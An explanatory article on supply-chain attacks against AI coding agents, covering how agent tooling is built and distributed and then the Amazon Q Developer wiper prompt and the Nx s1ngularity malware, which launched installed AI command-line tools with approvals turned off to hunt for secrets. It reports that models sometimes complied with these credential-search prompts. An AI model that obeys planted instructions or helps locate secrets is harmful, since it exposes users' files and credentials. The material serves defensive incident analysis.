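# Software supply-chain compromise of AI agent frameworks, command-line tools and editor extensions

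## The software between a person and a model, and how it reaches a computer

In a software supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with a program before it reaches its users by altering its source code, a component it depends on, the system that builds it or the service that distributes it. People then install the altered program themselves, often through a routine update. In 2025 and 2026 attackers used this method against the tooling layer, which is all the software between a person and an AI model. This software builds the request, delivers the answer and carries out actions on the person's computer. Much of it now runs models as agents. An agent is a model that a program runs in a loop so that the model can read files, run commands and call outside services as well as reply with text.

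Supply-chain attacks predate these tools. In 2020 investigators found that intruders had planted a backdoor in the build system of SolarWinds, a maker of network-management software, and that its signed updates had carried the backdoor to as many as 18,000 customers. In 2024 Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, traced a half-second delay in remote logins to a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression library common on Linux systems. A contributor had spent about two years earning the right to release new versions of the library. Coding agents are attractive targets for the same kind of attack because they already have the access that an intruder would otherwise need to gain.

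### One request, from keyboard to command

Coding agents come in several forms. A command-line tool (CLI), such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, is a program that the user starts by typing in a terminal. An editor extension adds similar abilities to a code editor. An agent framework is the program or library that runs the loop and determines what the model sees and may do. These forms overlap. Anthropic's Agent SDK, a framework that lets developers run the loop inside their own applications, includes a copy of Claude Code, so a computer can be running Claude Code even if nobody installed it separately.

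*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), by an OpenAI engineer, describes what happens when a developer starts Codex in a project folder and asks for a diagram in the project's readme file. Codex places this one-sentence request last, after general instructions, a list of tools the model may call, a note on file permissions and network access, any instructions from the user's settings, further instructions from several other sources, and a description of the current folder. Each message has a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in falling order of priority) that sets how much weight its content should have. OpenAI's server controls the system message, but the program on the developer's computer supplies the tool list and the general instructions. Whoever controls that program therefore controls most of the text the model works from.

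MCP servers, skills and agent configuration files can all add to this text. An MCP server is a connector that offers tools or data to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard. A skill is a package of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads to learn a task. Claude Code gives the model a short description of each skill at the start and loads the full text only when the skill is used. An agent configuration file sits in a project or home folder and sets the agent's instructions, permissions, connectors or automatic actions. Anthropic's glossary calls these automatic actions hooks and notes that they run at fixed points, such as the start of a session, "rather than at the model's discretion". A configuration file can therefore cause a command to run without a request from the model.

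Codex next sends the request and a credential over the network to the address in its settings. That address may belong to the provider, which is the company that runs the model, or to a model gateway, which is software or a service that passes requests from applications to one or more providers. In the arrangement that Anthropic describes for organisations, the gateway holds the provider's key, each developer has a lesser credential for the gateway, and the gateway can enforce budgets and log every request. This keeps the valuable key off laptops but puts both the key and the text of everyone's requests in one program. Anthropic does not audit other companies' gateway products.

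The model's reply arrives as a stream of text containing either a message for the user or a tool call, which names a tool and gives its arguments. Codex, not the model, runs the command on the computer. It then appends the output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back, so that each request is self-contained. One typed sentence can set off hundreds of these rounds before the model produces a closing message. Codex also draws the screen, so the user learns what the model wrote and what the computer did from the same program that ran the commands.

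Most of the programs along this path run with the user's own permissions.

| Step | Program in control | Whose permissions | Secrets within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building the request | The coding agent | The user's | Its own credential for the provider or gateway; any file the user can open |
| Supplying tools or data | A local MCP server, running as a separate process | Usually the user's | Credentials for the service it connects to; any file the user can open |
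| Forwarding the request | The gateway, if there is one | Its own, on a server | The provider's key; the text of requests and replies |
| Producing the reply | The provider's servers | The provider's | Whatever the request contains, including passwords from files the agent has read |
| Showing the answer and running actions | The coding agent and the commands it starts | The user's, less what a sandbox or rule blocks | Login keys, cloud credentials and publishing credentials stored on the computer |

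Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* states, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." Agents inside an editor have at least as much access. According to Microsoft's *Extension runtime security*, the component of the VS Code editor that runs extensions has the same permissions as the editor, so any extension can read and write files, open network connections and start other programs.

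Makers limit these actions. In Claude Code's manual mode, the user approves each file edit and shell command. In its auto mode, a second model, a classifier, reviews most actions and blocks those it rates as risky. Codex can run commands in a sandbox that restricts file and network access, but Bolin points out that the sandbox covers only Codex's own shell tool and that connectors must enforce their own limits. These measures limit what a model can do through an unaltered program, but an altered program could bypass them because the program itself asks the user for approval and starts the sandbox.

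Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer (2026) note in *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* that an agent on a personal laptop has the user's access, so it could leak any credential there, including the one it uses to identify itself to its model provider. They argue that this key has to stay hidden from the component that is supposed to use it. Few ordinary installations meet that condition, because a developer who logs in to a coding agent on a laptop normally leaves the credential where other programs under the same account can reach it.

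### From source code to an automatic update

Each of these programs reaches a computer through a release. Developers keep the source code in a shared repository. To release a version, they use a build pipeline, an automated system that tests the code, builds it into a package and uploads the package to a registry or marketplace. npm hosts JavaScript packages, PyPI hosts Python packages, and the Visual Studio Marketplace and Open VSX host editor extensions.

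The registry has to verify that an upload comes from the maker. The traditional proof is a publish token, a secret that lets its holder release new versions. Anyone who copies the token can publish under the maker's name from any computer while the token is valid. Trusted publishing replaces the stored token with a short-lived credential that the registry issues to one identified build pipeline. Provenance adds a verifiable record of the source and pipeline that produced a package.

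Both tie a release to a pipeline, but an intruder may be inside that pipeline. In September 2026 Google's threat intelligence group described a criminal group, tracked as UNC6780, that steals tokens from the memory of machines running build jobs on GitHub. *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* (Coker, 2026) reports that the group can then publish altered packages that still pass automated trust checks. Google's researchers also think AI assistants, by speeding up development, have probably led programmers to check other people's packages less carefully, though they did not measure this.

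On the user's side, a package manager downloads the package and its dependencies, the other packages it needs. A package may require an exact version of a dependency or accept a range of versions. If it accepts a range, a new release can be installed without anyone choosing it. Pinning means fixing a dependency to one exact, reviewed version. Many packages also contain an install script, code that runs automatically during installation. Anthropic's npm package for Claude Code, for example, uses one to put the right binary (the compiled program) in place for the user's operating system. But an attacker who can add a line to an install script can run code on the computer before anyone opens the tool.

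Updates reach the computer by the same route, usually without the user doing anything. Claude Code, when installed with Anthropic's own installer, checks for a new version at startup and periodically afterwards, installs it in the background and switches to it at the next start. The default channel delivers each release as soon as it is published. A "stable" channel runs about a week behind and skips releases with serious faults, and copies installed through most system package managers don't update until the user upgrades them. Fast updates deliver bad releases as quickly as security fixes. InfoQ's *VS Code 1.123 Adds Two-Hour Extension Update Delay* (2026) reports that, since June 2026, the editor has waited two hours before automatically installing a newly published extension version, although a user who clicks the update button gets it at once.

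Anthropic publishes a list of checksums (short fingerprints computed from a file) for the binaries in each release and, from version 2.1.89, signs the list. Users can check a binary against the list to confirm that it is the one Anthropic's release process signed. The check cannot reveal whether someone altered the source or the build before signing, as happened at SolarWinds.

Add-ons have their own authors and release paths. A single Claude Code plugin can bundle skills, hooks, connectors and subagents (agents that take on delegated work), and its author may have no connection with Anthropic. Marketplaces apply some checks. Microsoft's Marketplace scans every new extension and every update with several antivirus engines, runs extensions in an isolated machine to watch their behaviour, and signs them. It also keeps a block list of confirmed malicious extensions, which VS Code uninstalls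 automatically. VS Code asks users to confirm that they trust a publisher the first time they install one of its extensions. That confirmation applies to the publisher rather than a particular version, so it also covers a later update released from a stolen account.

Agent configuration files can reach a computer without going through the registry. They are stored in the project folder, so a developer who copies someone else's repository gets them too. Claude Code prompts the user to confirm that they trust a new folder and doesn't apply some settings until they do. A program already running on the computer can also write these files. According to Coker, the malware that Google described creates or modifies files in the hidden project folders of coding assistants, where they look like ordinary clutter.

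### Altered software and hostile text

News coverage of attacks on AI tools often conflates compromised tools, malicious add-ons and vulnerabilities. An attacker compromises a tool by changing the program or one of its official updates, so users install what appears to be the maker's own release. For example, the official Amazon Q Developer extension shipped with destructive instructions in July 2025. A malicious add-on is a connector, skill or extension that a user adds to an unaltered tool. Its author either intended harm from the start or made it harmful after people had come to rely on it. A vulnerability is a mistake in legitimate software that an attacker could exploit. If researchers report one and the maker fixes it before anyone exploits it, there is no victim, and counting it as an attack overstates the number of attacks.

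Prompt injection is text placed in material a model reads, such as a web page, an email, a bug report or a comment in a file, so that the model treats it as an instruction. It can work even when every program involved is exactly what its maker released. The attack depends on the model reading the text and acting on it, so a better-trained model or a stricter permission rule can stop it. But code in an altered extension or install script runs regardless of what the model would have done, and may run when no model is in use.

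Vyskočil and colleagues accordingly list supply-chain risk and prompt injection as separate risks. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) sorts 116 papers by the part of an agent that each concerns. It separates tool execution, the layer with much of the work on prompt injection, from an "ecosystem" layer that includes connectors and supply chains. Chu argues that a control in one layer cannot detect an attack localised in another. However, one of Chu's own examples is not clearly confined to one layer. A malicious MCP server that hides instructions in the descriptions of its tools enters through the ecosystem, but the attack works only if the model obeys those instructions.

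Skills raise the same difficulty, since a skill is largely written instructions and can do harm without containing any code. The most workable test is how the text arrived. If it came in a component that the tool installs or loads (an update, extension, connector, skill or configuration file), the event is a supply-chain compromise, even though the final step is an injected instruction. If the agent met the text while reading ordinary content during a task, the event is only prompt injection. One can also lead to the other. An attacker might plant instructions in a public bug report, use them to get a publish token from an agent that reads the report in a build pipeline, and then release an altered tool to people who never saw the report.

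### Five places where activity leaves a record

The provider's log holds the requests that reached the model and the replies it returned. Retention periods vary. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* gives a limit of 30 days for API inputs and outputs. There are exceptions for legal duties, enforcement of Anthropic's usage policy, services whose retention the customer controls, and separate agreements, some of which provide for no retention. A gateway can keep a parallel copy that the organisation controls.

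The transcript is the file where the tool records the conversation. Claude Code writes each message, tool use and result to a plain text file in the user's home folder so that a session can resume later. The file is deleted after 30 days by default, according to Anthropic's *Data usage*. Any program running under the user's account can read the file and could change it. Some organisations have a second copy elsewhere because Anthropic's compliance service captures local session transcripts, which are kept for six years by default, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*.

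A tool's log of actions is a separate stream of events for administrators. Claude Code can report each prompt, model request, permission decision, connector start and tool result to a collector that the organisation runs, but only if someone turns the export on. According to Anthropic's monitoring guide, the log by default omits the text of prompts, replies and tool arguments, and replaces the name of any connector the user has added with a generic label. An investigator could then learn that a shell command ran for four seconds and succeeded, but not which command it was. If an administrator turns the details on, the log includes the full command. Identifiers link log events to entries in the transcript, though Anthropic warns that the transcript format changes between versions and that these links can break. A project's configuration file cannot redirect the log to another collector, but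 it can switch off parts of the log unless the organisation has locked the setting.

The fourth place is the endpoint, the computer itself. Endpoint monitoring records processes, file changes and network connections, usually through the operating system or a security product, and does not depend on reports from the coding agent. It records a process started by an install script in the same way as one requested by a model. It does not record the conversation, so it can show that a program opened a credentials file, but not the request or reasoning that led to it.

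The maker and the registry hold the build and distribution records, which show how a version came to exist. These records consist of the source's change history, build pipeline logs, checksums, signatures, provenance, and a list of published versions with the time and publishing account for each. Users' computers hold hardly any of this information.

Output-level monitoring means checking what a model writes, including the tool calls it requests, for signs of harm. A provider can do this on its servers as the reply is produced, an organisation can do it at a gateway, and a coding agent can do it before carrying out an action, as Claude Code's auto mode does. An investigator can also do it afterwards from the provider's log or the transcript. Claude Code also scans tool results for suspicious content before the model acts on them, but this isn't output-level monitoring because it checks what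 the model reads. In Claude Code's action log, the event for a model's reply contains only its text, so a monitor that uses this log also needs the separate tool events, with their details switched on, to check tool calls.

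## Amazon Q Developer, July 2025: destructive instructions shipped in an official extension

In July 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS) released an official version of its coding assistant, Amazon Q Developer, that contained instructions to erase the user's files and cloud resources. The assistant comes as a VS Code extension and as a command-line tool. An outsider had added the instructions to the extension's open-source repository, and AWS's pipeline built and published them in version 1.84.0. The instructions did not take effect. AWS has since begun to retire the product. It closed new sign-ups in May 2026 and will stop supporting the editor plugins on 30 April 2027.

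### A build token with write access

AWS develops the extension in public on GitHub, where anyone can propose a change by opening a pull request. A maintainer has to accept the request before the change becomes part of the program, but a build pipeline often builds and tests the proposed code before anybody has read it. AWS used its own build service, CodeBuild, for this. *Memory Dump Issue in AWS CodeBuild* (AWS, 2025) describes the weakness. CodeBuild needs a credential for the repository, which was held in the build environment's memory. Because the build also ran code from the pull request, an outsider could submit code that copied the credential out of memory, even if no maintainer accepted the request.

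According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025, bulletin AWS-2025-015), the stolen token was "inappropriately scoped" and allowed its holder to commit code to the repository. The attacker also obtained the token for a second repository, which holds AWS's development kit for Microsoft's .NET platform. AWS told users of that kit that they didn't need to do anything.

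According to AWS's later account, the attacker didn't need a reviewer's approval because the stolen token was enough. In early coverage, Corey Quinn, a commentator on AWS, wrote in Last Week in AWS that a hacker had submitted a pull request and Amazon had merged it, which would have been a failure of human review.

Nobody outside AWS has shown exactly when the theft took place. Security researcher Michael Bargury's site, mbgsec (2025), quotes the attacker's claim to have opened a pull request in late June from an account with no access and received "admin credentials on a silver platter". Bargury searched an archive of public GitHub activity for June and found nothing in the repository from the account that later made the malicious commits. That doesn't disprove the claim, since the attacker could have used a different account. In The Stack's *Five questions for AWS after a troubling supply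 chain breach*, Bargury asked AWS to publish the pull requests that extracted the tokens and to say what else the tokens gave access to.

### Four days in the repository, a day and a half on release

AWS-2025-015 gives no date for the commit or for either release. The most detailed chronology is Zenity Labs' *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection*. Bargury, a co-founder of the security company Zenity, assembled it from public GitHub records. Times below are in UTC.

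| Date and time | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 July, 07:52 | The user lkmanka58 posts an insulting complaint about Amazon Q in the repository |
| 13 July, 20:10 | The same user commits the destructive instructions |
| 13 July, 20:30 | The same user changes the packaging script so that a release will include them |
| 17 July, 20:29 | AWS releases version 1.84.0 |
| 18 July, 23:21 | AWS reverses the change to the packaging script |
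| 19 July, 03:58 | AWS releases version 1.85.0 |
| 23 July, 14:02 | The news site 404 Media breaks the story |
| 24 July, 01:00 | AWS publishes its bulletin (the evening of 23 July on the US west coast) |

The bulletin covers only part of this sequence but is consistent with it, naming 1.84.0 as the only affected version and 1.85.0 as the replacement. Two news reports differ from the GitHub records on timing. Lazzaro (2025), in *AI coding tools exploded in 2025*, reports that the altered version was public for two days, but the GitHub records show about 31 and a half hours between the two releases. Toulas (2025), in *Amazon AI coding agent hacked to inject data wiping commands*, reports that researchers alerted Amazon on 23 July and that 1.85.0 followed the next day. According to the GitHub records, however, AWS had reversed the change and released 1.85.0 several days earlier. The records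 don't establish when Microsoft's Marketplace stopped offering 1.84.0.

So AWS had dealt with the code well before the public heard of it. Tom's Hardware's *Hacker injects malicious, potentially disk-wiping prompt into Amazon's AI coding assistant* reports that AWS also appears to have changed its rules for outside contributions on 18 July. These early responses are hard to reconcile with Quinn's assertion that Amazon acted only after a reporter asked questions, but they strengthen the complaint about late disclosure. The Information's *AWS Took its Time Disclosing Security Flaw in AI Coding Tool* pointed out that an earlier advisory would have let customers check their computers immediately. A former AWS manager told the publication that the silence was arguably a bigger mistake than the malicious code.

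AWS seems to have discovered the attack through the source history. It thanks researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Information Engineering for reporting the CodeBuild problem. Its security team then found the commit through "a deeper forensic analysis", according to an interim version of the bulletin quoted in AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q*. AWS has not dated the researchers' report. It advised other CodeBuild customers to check their repository logs for unusual activity by the credentials they had given the service.

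### Instructions in place of destructive code

The attacker wrote a paragraph of English instructions for an AI agent, instead of the commands that a computer-wiping program normally contains. They asked the agent to return the computer almost to its factory state, starting with the user's home folder, then to find any saved AWS logins and delete the servers, stored data and user accounts that those logins gave access to. They also asked it to keep a list of what it had deleted.

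The altered extension was meant to start Amazon Q's command-line tool and pass it this paragraph. The model behind the tool would then have had to produce the deletion commands, as JFrog's *Amazon Q VS Code Extension Compromised with Malicious Code* (2025) explains. The attacker had also set the call to skip the tool's usual requests for approval, according to Zenity Labs, so a user at the keyboard would have had no chance to refuse. This was a supply-chain compromise with an injected instruction as its final step. (The later flaw in AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026), which let a project folder's configuration files run commands, needed no change to the product.)

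The method appeals to attackers because an agent can find out for itself which files and accounts a particular computer holds, but it also makes the result less certain. The catalogue PromptRiskDB lists this case as an example of an attacker deploying an AI agent, and notes that doing so means giving up some control. Here the outcome would have depended on whether the user had a working copy of the command-line tool and whether the model complied. AWS's bulletins do not address whether the model would have complied, and because the call failed, there was no reply for a monitor to examine.

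AWS's account of that failure changed over two days. In its 23 July bulletin, AWS wrote that someone had "attempted" an unapproved change and that the issue had not affected end users. In the 25 July revision, AWS acknowledged that the code had shipped with the extension and was still in every installed copy of version 1.84.0. It attributed the lack of damage to a syntax error that left the code "unsuccessful in executing".

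Wiz, a cloud-security company that later examined CodeBuild, says in *CodeBreach* that the code did run on users' machines but failed because of a typo. The two accounts are compatible because the attacker's code ran but could not launch the agent. According to the vulnerability entry in Tenable's *CVE-2025-8217*, the added code runs when the extension starts, but a syntax error prevents it from making a successful call to the command-line tool. Amazon issued the underlying record, whose title in GCVE's *CVE-2025-8217* calls the script "inert".

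The attacker claimed the defect was deliberate. 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* reports the attacker's claims that the aim was to expose Amazon's "security theater" and that the same access could have done far more damage. SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025) quotes the attacker more fully, calling the code a wiper "designed to be defective" and a test of whether Amazon would admit to poor security. AWS's finding is equally consistent with a deliberate defect and an honest mistake. The attacker complained publicly before and after the release and chose to speak to a reporter. This suggests someone who wanted attention, but it doesn't show that the error was intentional, which only the attacker has vouched for.

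News reports gave the number of installations as nearly one million. SC Media put it at more than 964,000 since the extension first appeared in the Marketplace. That total covers every version, and AWS's bulletins do not give the number of people who received 1.84.0 during its short release. No one is known to have lost anything.

AWS maintains that the incident affected no customer resources, and repeated this to Lazzaro in December. On the day the story broke, Quinn objected that AWS couldn't know this, because the list of deletions would have been on the customer's own computer. The objection was fair at the time, but AWS's later explanation mostly answers it. If the error stopped every call to the agent, nobody needs to search individual computers for damage from these instructions. Anyone with a copy of 1.84.0 can check the code to see whether it did. The explanation does not cover other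 uses of the stolen tokens, so Bargury's questions about their permissions still matter.

### Why review missed the change

The attacker used the stolen token to bypass pull-request approval, and according to AWS, the release process then included the malicious change automatically. The change stayed in the repository for four days, and no one stopped the release. Three people reviewed AWS's reversal of the change. Zenity Labs found that this was more review than neighbouring changes in the repository had received.

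The attacker also made the change hard to notice. The instructions were in a file outside the main branch, from which AWS builds releases. In the main branch, the attacker only added code to the packaging script to fetch that file. The code worked only in a production build, so AWS's tests did not exercise it. Its description was copied from another contributor's ordinary change. The attacker placed the instructions in a backup file that the same contributor's account had added 44 minutes earlier. Zenity Labs could not determine whether that contributor was involved. In The Stack, Bargury noted that the attacker had waited for a Sunday, and argued that such care showed more skill than the crude instructions suggested.

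The Marketplace was not well placed to catch the instructions either. Microsoft scans extensions for known malware and test-runs them to look for harmful behaviour. The instructions were a paragraph of English, which is not known malware, and a test machine without Amazon Q's command-line tool would have had no agent to read them. The release would also have passed a check on the publisher's identity, because it came from AWS.

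Matt Moore, chief technology officer of the software-security company Chainguard, told The Stack that AI "wasn't the problem. It was the bait." Moore blamed a long-lived credential and missing protections on the repository. His explanation of how the attacker got in is persuasive, since the same token could have been used to ship an ordinary backdoor to the same users. But the form of the payload mattered to anyone inspecting the release, who would have had to recognise a piece of prose as the destructive part.

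### Repairs to CodeBuild, and a second way in

AWS revoked and replaced the stolen credentials, deleted the malicious code and withdrew version 1.84.0 from distribution. It told customers to remove existing copies, including any modified versions made by others, and published the altered file's checksum so customers could identify it.

AWS also gave CodeBuild extra protection against reading credentials from memory, but warned that a build runs the contributor's code and so gives that code access to everything in the build environment. It more strongly recommended not building outsiders' pull requests automatically. AWS's *Amazon CodeBuild User Guide document history* dates a new control over these builds to 7 August 2025. According to AWS's *Pull request comment approval*, a build of an outsider's request does not start until a trusted contributor has reviewed the change and posted a comment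 naming the exact commit to build. The control is on by default for new projects.

Older projects had other defences, and later that month Wiz found a way past one of them. Four AWS repositories built pull requests only from approved GitHub accounts, which CodeBuild identified by number, but the check accepted any account whose number contained an approved one. GitHub numbers accounts in sequence, so new, longer numbers regularly contain old, shorter ones. Wiz registered a matching account and submitted a pull request to AWS's development kit for JavaScript that fixed a real bug and carried code to extract the repository credential. The credential was in the memory of a process that AWS's July protection did not cover.

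That gave Wiz administrative control of the JavaScript kit's repository. An attacker with the same control could have reached many more systems than through the Amazon Q extension. Wiz estimates that 66% of cloud environments contain the kit, and AWS's own web console uses it. Wiz released nothing and reported the problem on 25 August 2025. AWS corrected the account checks within 48 hours and revoked the credential. In September, it extended its memory protection.

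AWS and Wiz described the fault differently when they made the finding public in January 2026. AWS's *Unanchored ACCOUNT_ID webhook filters for CodeBuild* (2026) attributes it to mistakes in the settings of four projects rather than to CodeBuild, and reports that an audit of AWS's logs found no sign that anyone else had exploited them. The faulty account checks were project settings, but the credential was accessible because of how CodeBuild handled builds. Wiz cautions that the credential remains in memory even after the September fix, and that an attacker who gained higher privileges on the build machine could still read it.

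## Nx, August 2025: malware that used the AI tools already installed

On 26 August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a free tool that JavaScript developers use to build and test large projects. The malware collected passwords and keys from each computer it reached. Nx is not an AI product, but the malware also started any AI coding agent it found and gave it written instructions to help with the search. The attackers used Claude Code, Google's Gemini tool and Amazon Q as their makers had released them, whereas the attack on Amazon Q Developer a month earlier had relied on an altered AI product. The Nx attack became known as s1ngularity, after the names of the repositories in which the stolen data appeared.

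### A pull request title that ran as a command

On 21 August, the Nx team added a check on pull request titles to its GitHub pipeline. The check pasted each title into a shell script, so a command written in a title would run. GitHub normally gives an outsider's pull request few permissions, but the team had chosen a trigger that runs with the permissions of the project's repository. GitHub's documentation warns about this trigger. OSV's *MAL-2025-41436* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, reproduces Nx's advisory on what followed.

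The check had no access to the npm publish token, which only the release pipeline used. Strumpflohner's postmortem for Nx, *S1ngularity*, describes two settings that let an attacker get from the check to the release pipeline. The repository still had GitHub's original default, which let every automated job write to it. GitHub had switched to a read-only default in February 2023, but only for new repositories. The release pipeline also had a manual start option, which any program with a suitable credential could use.

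On 24 August, the attacker opened a pull request whose title was a command. The command used the check's repository credential to create a branch containing an altered script and to start the release pipeline on that branch. The script sent the publish token to an outside web address. The pipeline released nothing that day, and the attacker deleted the traces. Two days later, the attacker used the token to publish directly to npm.

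By then the team thought it had fixed the flaw. Security researcher Adnan Khan had described it on X about six hours after the check was added, and the team removed the check from the main branch the next afternoon, within half an hour of noticing his post. But for this kind of trigger, GitHub runs the version of the check in the branch that the pull request proposes to change. Other branches still had the check, and the team believes the attacker targeted one of them. GitHub Security Lab found two branches with the faulty check even after Nx had tightened its publishing rules.

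The public warning may have helped the attacker. Gooding (2025) points out in *Nx Investigation Reveals GitHub Actions Workflow Exploit Led to npm Token Theft* that Khan's post pressured Nx to act but also explained how to use the flaw to steal an npm token. Nx has since published instructions for reporting flaws privately.

An AI tool seems to have written the check. Houwing (2025), in *GitHub Actions learnings from the recent nx hack*, quotes a label attached to it, "Generated with Claude Code", and concludes that none of the people involved knew of the danger. Snyk's *Weaponizing AI Coding Agents for Malware in the Nx Malicious Package* (2025) more cautiously describes the code as "estimated to have been generated by Claude Code". Neither Nx's advisory nor its postmortem mentions this. The label is good evidence that Claude Code contributed, but it doesn't show how much a person wrote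 or changed.

The mistake isn't specific to AI, either. Snyk compares the case to a December 2024 attack on the Ultralytics Python package, which also began with text that a GitHub pipeline ran as code. Nx required its owners to approve every pull request, so a human reviewer had presumably approved the check. Houwing notes that GitHub's free code scanner would have caught the flaw. Nx turned on the scanner seven minutes after removing the check from the main branch, and the scanner reported nothing critical.

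### What the packages did on installation

The attackers published 19 malicious versions of eight Nx packages in about two hours. Each contained an install script that exited immediately on Windows. On macOS and Linux, the script copied the computer's environment variables (settings that often include keys), the user's GitHub token and the npm settings file, which can hold publish tokens.

The script also looked for the command-line tools of Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q. It started each one it found with its approval requests turned off, and gave it an English prompt to search the computer and save a list of file locations. The first versions targeted cryptocurrency wallets and private keys, and later ones text and configuration files more generally.

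The agent only had to produce the list, because in the code that Snyk published, the script itself read and copied the listed files. A model could do everything the attackers needed from it without opening a file that contained a secret. Early reports named wallets and SSH keys (used for remote logins) among the malware's targets. In Snyk's copy of the code, only the AI search looked for these.

The script created a public repository in the victim's own GitHub account and uploaded the data there in an encoding that anyone could reverse. If it couldn't get a GitHub token, it uploaded nothing. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* suggests that the attackers chose this method to avoid having to acquire their own server. The script also added a line to the victim's terminal settings that tried to shut down the computer whenever a new terminal opened.

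Some victims had no Nx projects. Nx Console, an editor extension from the same company, fetched the latest version of Nx at startup just to check its version number, so opening the editor was enough to run the malware, although nobody had altered the extension. (In May 2026, attackers released an altered version of Nx Console.) Wiz's *s1ngularity* (2025), its first report on the attack, found that many infections on developers' machines had come through the extension. The malware had also run in some build pipelines.

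### Four hours, five hours or twelve

Nx reports four hours of exposure, roughly the time from the first malicious release, at 22:32 UTC on 26 August, to npm's removal of the affected versions of the main package at 02:44 the next day. Kurmi (2025), in *s1ngularity*, gives five hours and 20 minutes by counting until Nx revoked the compromised account's access. Two related packages stayed on npm until 10:20, nearly 12 hours after their release.

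Kurmi estimates Nx's normal weekly downloads at 4 million, Gooding at 4.6 million, and Strumpflohner at 6 million. These figures don't measure how many people received the malware.

The Nx team learned of the attack from users. One posted a report in the Nx repository two hours after the first malicious release, and a team member noticed it about an hour and a half later. The team saw that the malicious versions, unlike recent genuine ones, had no provenance, and concluded that they had not come from its own pipeline. This helped the investigation but did not protect users, because npm installs packages with or without provenance. The team later used GitHub's audit logs to work out how the token had leaked.

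Records on the infected computers could also have revealed the attack. Kurmi's company, StepSecurity, ran one of the malicious versions in a test pipeline with its own monitoring tool. The tool recorded the install script contacting GitHub and starting GitHub's command-line tool to get a token, neither of which an ordinary installation of Nx should do.

GitHub hid the repositories of stolen data at about 09:00 UTC on 27 August, after roughly eight hours in which anyone could have copied them. Wiz and GitGuardian's *The Nx s1ngularity Attack* (2025) counted the losses separately.

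| Measure | Wiz | GitGuardian |
|---|---|---|
| Where stolen data appeared | More than 1,700 users' accounts | 1,346 repositories, 1,079 of them with at least one secret |
| Distinct secrets in that data | More than 2,000 | 2,349 |
| Private repositories later made public | More than 6,700, from at least 480 accounts | 10,767 |
| Secrets in those repositories | Thousands of valid ones | 82,901, of which 11,168 were valid |

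In a second wave, which Wiz says began on the afternoon of 28 August and lasted about ten hours, someone used the stolen GitHub tokens to rename victims' private repositories and make them public. The tokens still worked because hiding the stolen data had not cancelled the credentials in it. More than 24 hours after GitHub acted, Wiz found that almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens were still valid. The share was still almost 80% on the evening of 29 August and fell to about 5% only after GitHub revoked tokens in bulk. On 31 August, a third and smaller wave exposed more than 500 repositories belonging to one organisation.

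The two companies' figures for the second wave are far apart, and neither explains the gap. Wiz presents its own as minimums.

### How often the AI tools complied

The AI search failed on most computers. Wiz estimates that only about half of the victims had at least one of the three tools. Most of those had Claude, while about 15% of all victims had Gemini and 5% had Amazon Q. The search also failed for some users who had a tool, because they had run out of credit or had faulty login settings. In some cases, Claude Code still required the user to accept the mode that skips approvals.

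When the request reached Claude, it refused almost a quarter of the time. Wiz saw similar behaviour in Amazon Q, which runs on Claude models, and fewer refusals from Gemini. But almost a quarter of the Gemini attempts failed because the tool could work only within certain folders by default. Across all three tools, many searches covered only Nx's own folder and returned the same 14 or 15 harmless files.

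Overall, Wiz found that the AI search led to stolen data in under a quarter of cases. Wiz does not define a case, but the figure fits its full sample of victims, in which 250 of more than a thousand cases involved leaked files. The more than 20,000 leaked files contained fewer than 100 distinct valid secrets, mostly keys for AI services and cloud platforms. Wiz saw no successful theft of cryptocurrency.

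GitGuardian found an AI tool on 33% of the compromised systems. The malware tried to use one on 366 systems, and on 95 of them, or 26%, the tool produced the list. GitGuardian attributes many of the failures to refusals, and some tools did return messages declining to help with what looked like credential theft. But refusals can't explain all 271 failures, because Wiz found many ordinary faults. If many of the 95 lists named only Nx's own files, then not all of them were useful to the attackers.

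In *Analysing the AI used in the Nx Attack*, Paul McCarty, a researcher at the security company Safety, identified at least four versions of the request and tried to reproduce the results by running each with Claude and Gemini on a single Mac. Success rates ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the version and the tool. The same request could also fail on one run and work on the next, and one combination succeeded in two of ten attempts. Successful runs listed anywhere from 89 to about 408,000 files, so even a success might leave an attacker with a great deal to sort through. The percentages are rough because they come from so few runs on one computer, but the results were clearly inconsistent. McCarty thinks the attackers hadn't tested the later versions and were experimenting on their victims.

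These results concern the models and default settings of August 2025. They show that refusals prevented some thefts, but only of files the AI search would have found. The install script used its own code to take the GitHub and npm tokens.

### A new method that added little

Kurmi called this the first known case of malware using developers' AI command-line tools, though the same article elsewhere says "one of the first". Snyk also used the weaker wording. Google Threat Intelligence Group, which calls the malware QUIETVAULT, listed it among the malware with novel AI capabilities that it detected in 2025.

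Two cases from the previous month qualify the claim. The altered Amazon Q extension was meant to start an agent on the user's computer but failed. LameHug, malware that Ukraine's computer emergency team reported in July, sent requests to a model hosted online and ran the commands it returned. Nx seems to be the earliest of the three cases in which malware used agents that victims had installed themselves for part of its work.

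Wiz doubts that the attackers gained much from using AI. *The emerging use of malware invoking AI*, its review of these incidents, argues that they could have generated the search code on their own computers and packaged it with the malware. They could then have tested it, no model could have refused to run it, and the AI companies would have had no record of the requests. Wiz acknowledges that generated commands vary from run to run, which makes them harder for security software to recognise, and that such software may trust an AI tool more than an unknown program. Isolated test machines may also lack an agent, as in the Amazon Q case. Wiz still believes that the attackers used AI mainly for its novelty.

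The counts support this view. Ordinary code took the GitHub tokens that made the second wave possible, while the AI search added fewer than 100 valid secrets. McCarty's tests also show that the task hardly needed a model. In one, Gemini carried out the request with a standard file-search command that any programmer could have written in advance. Gemini did correct the command when it first failed because it was incompatible with the Mac, but that ability to adapt helped little in a search for familiar kinds of file.

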